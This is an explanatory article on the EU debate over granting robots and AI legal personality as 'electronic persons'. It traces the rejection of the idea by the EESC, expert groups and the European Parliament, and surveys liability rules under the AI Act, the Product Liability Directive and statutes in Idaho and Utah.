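Compulsory insurance of €1 million would fully compensate both victims in the hypothetical accident. It would also restore some deterrence, even if the robot cannot be deterred, because an insurer can charge more for a model that causes many accidents. But if an accident costs €3 million, the victims must bear the remaining €2 million themselves and cannot recover it from the manufacturer. Wagner accepts that there may be reasons to limit what manufacturers pay, but he wants legislators to debate such a limit openly instead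 of hiding it in the concept of an electronic person.

Insurance therefore answers the shielding objection up to the amount insured. It also makes the electronic person look unnecessary. Car accident victims in the EU can already claim directly from the car's insurer, and no country had to make cars legal persons to allow this. For accidents, personhood would mainly add protection for the people behind the robot once the insurance runs out, which is what critics object to.

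Wagner makes one exception, for robots that users assemble from different makers' hardware and software, or whose safety features users tamper with. A victim may be unable to tell which component failed. An electronic person would give the victim a single defendant, and its insurer would pursue whoever was responsible. This is the best practical argument for the status, although compulsory insurance on the robot could achieve the same. Wagner advised legislators to concentrate on product liability until such robots are common.

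That alternative has difficulties too. Wagner sees no easy test for whether an algorithm is defective. Comparing it with a human driver is misleading, because machines and people cause different accidents. Comparing it with other algorithms would make all but the best one on the market defective, so every other manufacturer would bear the full cost of its accidents.

### What more capable AI changes

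In 2018, Delcker wrote that machines built to play Go or categorise images could do essentially nothing else. AI systems in 2026 hold conversations, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The open letter's complaint about overrated capabilities is now much less convincing, at least for software. So is Nevejans's confident claim that no machine could take part in legal life without a human directing it. A program that finds a supplier, negotiates the price and places the order does most of what a human agent does, even if the law attributes the contract to its owner.

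Bryson's claim that penalties cannot matter to an AI system is also less secure. A system that needs money to pursue its goals might plan to avoid losing it, even if it feels no fear or shame. But courts would then be relying on a motive that the developer had trained into the system, perhaps by accident, and that the next round of training could remove, so fining the developer is still more reliable.

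Human-like behaviour makes the moral premise more contested but does not refute it. Hughes argued in 2018 that existing robots had no moral standing, but that future ones might, and that they should then have rights. Bryson and her co-authors had already argued that even moral rights would not settle the legal question, because the law would still have to weigh them against the rights of existing persons. Governments may act before philosophers agree. Saudi Arabia made the humanoid robot Sophia a citizen in 2017, and Pagallo saw this as a sign that such decisions can be arbitrary and even bizarre.

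The objection that electronic personhood would shield firms from liability applies however capable the machine is. If anything, a firm gains more from handing risky work to a thinly funded electronic person that can do it well. Software that keeps running after its owner has disappeared is a harder case for the objection, because nobody is left to take out insurance or to be sued. Any money the software holds would then be worth seizing, and giving it legal status might make this simpler.

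But lawmakers would first have to decide what counts as the legal person. The clause is written for separate robots, each responsible for its own acts. Pagallo pointed out that robots increasingly share what they learn over a network, and Wagner noted that one algorithm may run a whole fleet. If a delivery robot learns to cut close to corners and a thousand others pick up the habit overnight, there is little reason to make only the robot that hits a pedestrian liable for the damages.

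## What did EU institutions and EU law do with the proposal?

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, opposed any form of legal personality for robots or AI in paragraph 1.12 of an opinion on AI in general, adopted on 31 May 2017. The Dutch member Catelijne Muller drafted the opinion, which passed by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions, according to its Polish edition, *Sztuczna inteligencja* (EESC, 2017).

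Its main reason was moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. Liability law compensates victims and also gives people a reason to prevent harm. In a later position paper, the EESC (2019) wrote that legal personality would "hollow out" this preventive effect, and that both developers and users of AI might become careless. Wagner made the same argument about manufacturers in 2018.

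The committee also called the comparison with companies misplaced, arguing that a natural person is always ultimately responsible for a company. This is wrong about debts, since shareholders normally lose only what they invested. It is more convincing about control, since directors decide what a company does and courts can sometimes hold them personally liable. But the committee did not need to reject the comparison, because it supports the worry about moral hazard. Owners of a company with few assets can also take risks at other people's expense.

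### The Commission's replies

By then the Commission had already answered Parliament. Parltrack lists the reply as SP(2017)310, and the law firm Covington, in a National Law Review summary, dates it to 16 May 2017. The Commission considered a robotics agency unnecessary and proposed a high-level advisory body instead. It was also unsure whether the law needed the common definitions of robots that Parliament had requested.

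The Commission had begun to evaluate whether the 1985 product liability directive was adequate for advanced robots. It would also consider making whoever creates a risk, or whoever is best able to manage it, liable for the resulting damage. Covington's list of initiatives does not include electronic personhood.

The Commission published its first AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, on 25 April 2018. The strategy did not include legal personality, as Nevejans had feared it would. The Commission concentrated on investment, and PubAffairs Bruxelles reports that it raised research funding to €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020. On liability, it promised guidance on the 1985 directive and a report on possible gaps in the law.

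The Commission also set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018. In June 2019 the group urged policymakers not to give AI systems or robots legal personality, a step it considered incompatible with human responsibility and a significant moral hazard.

### The 2019 report on liability

A separate expert group, appointed by the Commission but independent of it, examined liability in detail in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, 2019). The group thought that national laws already gave victims at least basic protection, but saw that complex or self-learning technology could make some justified claims too hard to win.

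They found legal personality unnecessary because even the harm done by fully autonomous machines generally results from risks that people or companies have created. Where it does not, they preferred to place new duties on people and companies rather than create a new kind of legal person. This judgement concerned liability at the time, and they took no position on whether an AI system might one day sit on a company's board.

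The experts accepted that a legal person could in theory have only obligations and no rights. But such a person could not pay victims, so lawmakers would have to assign funds to each electronic person. This would in effect cap liability at the amount assigned. Victims whose losses exceeded that amount would then seek the rest from the people behind the machine, which the experts called "piercing the electronic veil". If the machine were to earn its own money, the law would also have to decide how it acquires property and makes contracts.

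The experts illustrated the problem with a self-driving car that is liable in place of its operator. If the car has too little money, its victims will try to sue whoever benefits from using it. If it has enough money and insurance to pay what victims would receive anyway, its legal personality is "a mere formality". The experts proposed a claim against the operator for victims who would otherwise have no claim against anyone.

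They defined the operator as the person who controls the risk of using the technology and benefits from its use. They recommended strict liability for operators of technology that can typically cause significant harm in public spaces, and named AI-driven delivery robots as candidates. Household appliances would usually not qualify, nor would industrial robots in a closed factory. But if a malfunctioning factory robot left the building and hit a passer-by, the factory should pay even without proof of fault.

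A robot can have more than one operator. In the accident at the corner, the delivery firm decides where and when the robot works, which makes it the "frontend" operator. The company that continually updates the software and shares what the fleet has learned is the "backend" operator. The experts would hold the operator with more control over the risk strictly liable. This rule could lead to litigation, so they advised legislators to specify in advance who is liable for which technology.

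The report also includes these duties and rules of evidence:

- Operators of less dangerous technology should choose a suitable system, monitor it and maintain it, and pay for damage if they carelessly fail to do so.
- A firm that uses a machine in place of a human assistant should be liable for it as it would be for the assistant, much as Teubner had proposed.
- Producers should be liable for defects that appear after the sale, as long as they control the updates.
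- Producers should build in logging where a record would normally be essential to explain an accident. If the record is missing, the court should presume what it would have proved, unless the defendant shows otherwise.

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies also kept insurance and compensation funds. It considered compulsory insurance more suitable when the potential harm was more severe and the operator was less likely to be able to pay. A fund could compensate people with valid claims that nobody can satisfy. Unlike the fund in the 2017 resolution, it could also help when insurance exists but doesn't cover the full claim.

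### Parliament's reversal in 2020

Parliament abandoned electronic personhood on 20 October 2020, when it adopted the legislative initiative resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The rapporteur was Axel Voss, a German member of the EPP. In paragraph 7 MEPs noted that it is "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems", since the harm nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. They accepted that it may be impossible to trace a harmful act back to a particular human decision, but wrote that the law can then hold liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk.

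This time MEPs attached the text of a complete regulation. As CMS's *Regulating high-risk AI* explains, operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable for damage the systems caused. They could not avoid liability by showing that they had taken care or that the system had acted autonomously, though they would not be liable for force majeure, meaning extraordinary events beyond their control. Operators of all other AI systems would be liable unless they could show that they were not at fault.

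The new text kept much of the 2017 resolution:

| Point | 2017 resolution | 2020 resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | An option to examine | Unnecessary |
| Basis of liability | Strict liability or risk management, after an evaluation | Strict liability for operators of high-risk systems, presumed fault for other operators |
| Insurance | Compulsory for certain categories of robot | Compulsory for operators of high-risk systems |
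| Compensation fund | A supplement to insurance | No publicly funded EU scheme |
| Ceiling for death or injury | Ruled out | €2 million |
| Ceiling for property damage | Possible, amount not stated | €1 million |

MEPs made the person who controls the risk strictly liable, which combined the two approaches they had left open in 2017. Both victims of the hypothetical accident would receive full compensation if the law listed the delivery robot as high-risk.

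The ceilings made the scheme easier to insure but less generous to injured people than the 2017 resolution. The €2 million ceiling was also the total for everyone injured in the same incident. If a self-driving bus injured ten people and each lost €500,000, they would receive €200,000 each. They could still claim the rest from the producer if the bus was defective. Otherwise, they would face much the same shortfall as the victims of an electronic person with too little money. Voss's first draft had set the ceiling for injuries at €10 million.

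Parliament adopted two other resolutions on AI that day, one on ethics and one on intellectual property. In the intellectual property resolution, it again rejected legal personality for AI, arguing that such a status would weaken the incentives of human creators.

### The AI Act and its AI Office

The Commission did not propose Voss's regulation. It worked first on preventing harm, and in April 2021 proposed the AI Act, which became law in 2024. The Act places its duties on providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market under their own name, and on deployers, who use one in their work, but not on the AI system itself.

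Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test for accuracy and security, keep technical documentation, enable automatic logging, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep the logs for at least six months. An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

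The Act also gave the EU something like the agency that the Commission had refused in 2017, though with a different job. This body, the AI Office, is a department of the Commission and mainly supervises general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. It can demand information from providers and evaluate their models, and the Commission can fine providers that break the rules. These powers go beyond the advising and monitoring that MEPs had in mind for the agency. National authorities enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems.

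The Act's public database is a weaker substitute for the robot register that MEPs had wanted. Providers enter certain high-risk systems in it, but each entry describes a system on the market rather than an individual machine, so a pedestrian could not use it to identify a robot on the street or find out who insures it.

The Act also does not compensate injured people, even if they complain to the authorities, and its fines go to public budgets. A breach of the Act may help to prove carelessness in a lawsuit, but the right to damages has to come from another law.

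### The withdrawn directive and the new one

The Commission proposed two such laws on 28 September 2022. The AI liability directive would have left fault liability to national law but made fault easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Once a claimant had shown that the defendant had breached a relevant duty, it would also have let the court presume, under certain conditions, that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output.

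This would not have resolved the accident at the corner, because the pedestrian would still have had to show that somebody was at fault. The Commission left the core of the 2020 resolution, strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators, to a review due five years after the directive took effect. In *Artificial intelligence liability directive*, the EESC welcomed the proposal but feared that judges would interpret it in different ways, and asked for clearer definitions. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it completed the withdrawal that October.

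The other proposal became the 2024 Product Liability Directive. It replaces the 1985 directive for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the old rules still cover products already on sale by then. The new directive treats software as a product, whether it is built into a robot, downloaded, or running on someone else's servers. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

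The pedestrian at the corner has a much better case under these rules. When a court decides whether the robot was defective, it must consider the robot's ability to keep learning after the sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer cannot object that the robot learned the behaviour after the sale if the learning software was still under the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer may also have to disclose evidence, and if the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

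The pedestrian could still go uncompensated. Manufacturers are not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, unless national law excludes this defence. The 2019 experts wanted to abolish it for new digital technologies. The directive also does not require manufacturers to take out insurance. If the manufacturer is insolvent, member states may compensate victims from a fund, but they are not required to have one.

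The shopkeeper in the hypothetical accident cannot claim compensation under the directive, which excludes property used only for professional purposes. Compensation for the shop front therefore depends on national law or the shopkeeper's own insurance.

### Harms without an EU-wide rule

Several kinds of harm remain outside any general EU rule on liability for AI:

- **Damage caused by operators.** If a delivery firm sends a sound robot through a crowd, national law decides whether the firm is liable and whether the victim must prove fault.
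- **Damage to business property,** such as the shop front, and any other loss suffered by a company.
- **Purely financial loss,** for example when a trading program makes bad investments but injures nobody and destroys nothing.
- **Discrimination and invasion of privacy.** The Product Liability Directive does not compensate for these by themselves. EU data protection and equality laws offer remedies in some cases, but only if someone has broken them.

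Compulsory insurance also has gaps. EU law requires it for motor vehicles, but since 2023 the definition has excluded machines that cannot go faster than 14 kilometres an hour, such as many pavement delivery robots. Member states may require insurance for these robots, and the 2020 resolution would have made it compulsory across the EU if they counted as high-risk.

### Leaving personhood out and forbidding it

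The EU has neither created nor prohibited electronic persons. The statements against legal personality from 2017 to 2020 are all in opinions, reports and non-binding resolutions. A member state could in principle give a robot legal personality under its own law.

A member state could not use electronic personhood to release manufacturers from liability, because the Product Liability Directive does not let member states make its rules stricter or more lenient. A manufacturer would remain liable for a defective robot even if national law made the robot liable too. This answers much of the objection that personhood would shield manufacturers. Operators have no such EU-wide liability, so a national law could still shift their debts to a robot.

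Two American states went further than the EU. In 2022 Idaho enacted a law under which artificial intelligence, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". A 2024 Utah statute bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, land, bodies of water, plants, animals and the weather. The lists suggest that legislators were at least as worried about rights for rivers and animals as about rights for robots.

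Courts in Idaho and Utah cannot treat an AI system as a legal person under state law, even for a narrow purpose such as holding money for accident victims, unless the legislature changes the statute. In both states, ordinary liability law still determines who pays when a robot injures someone, as it does for operators in the EU.
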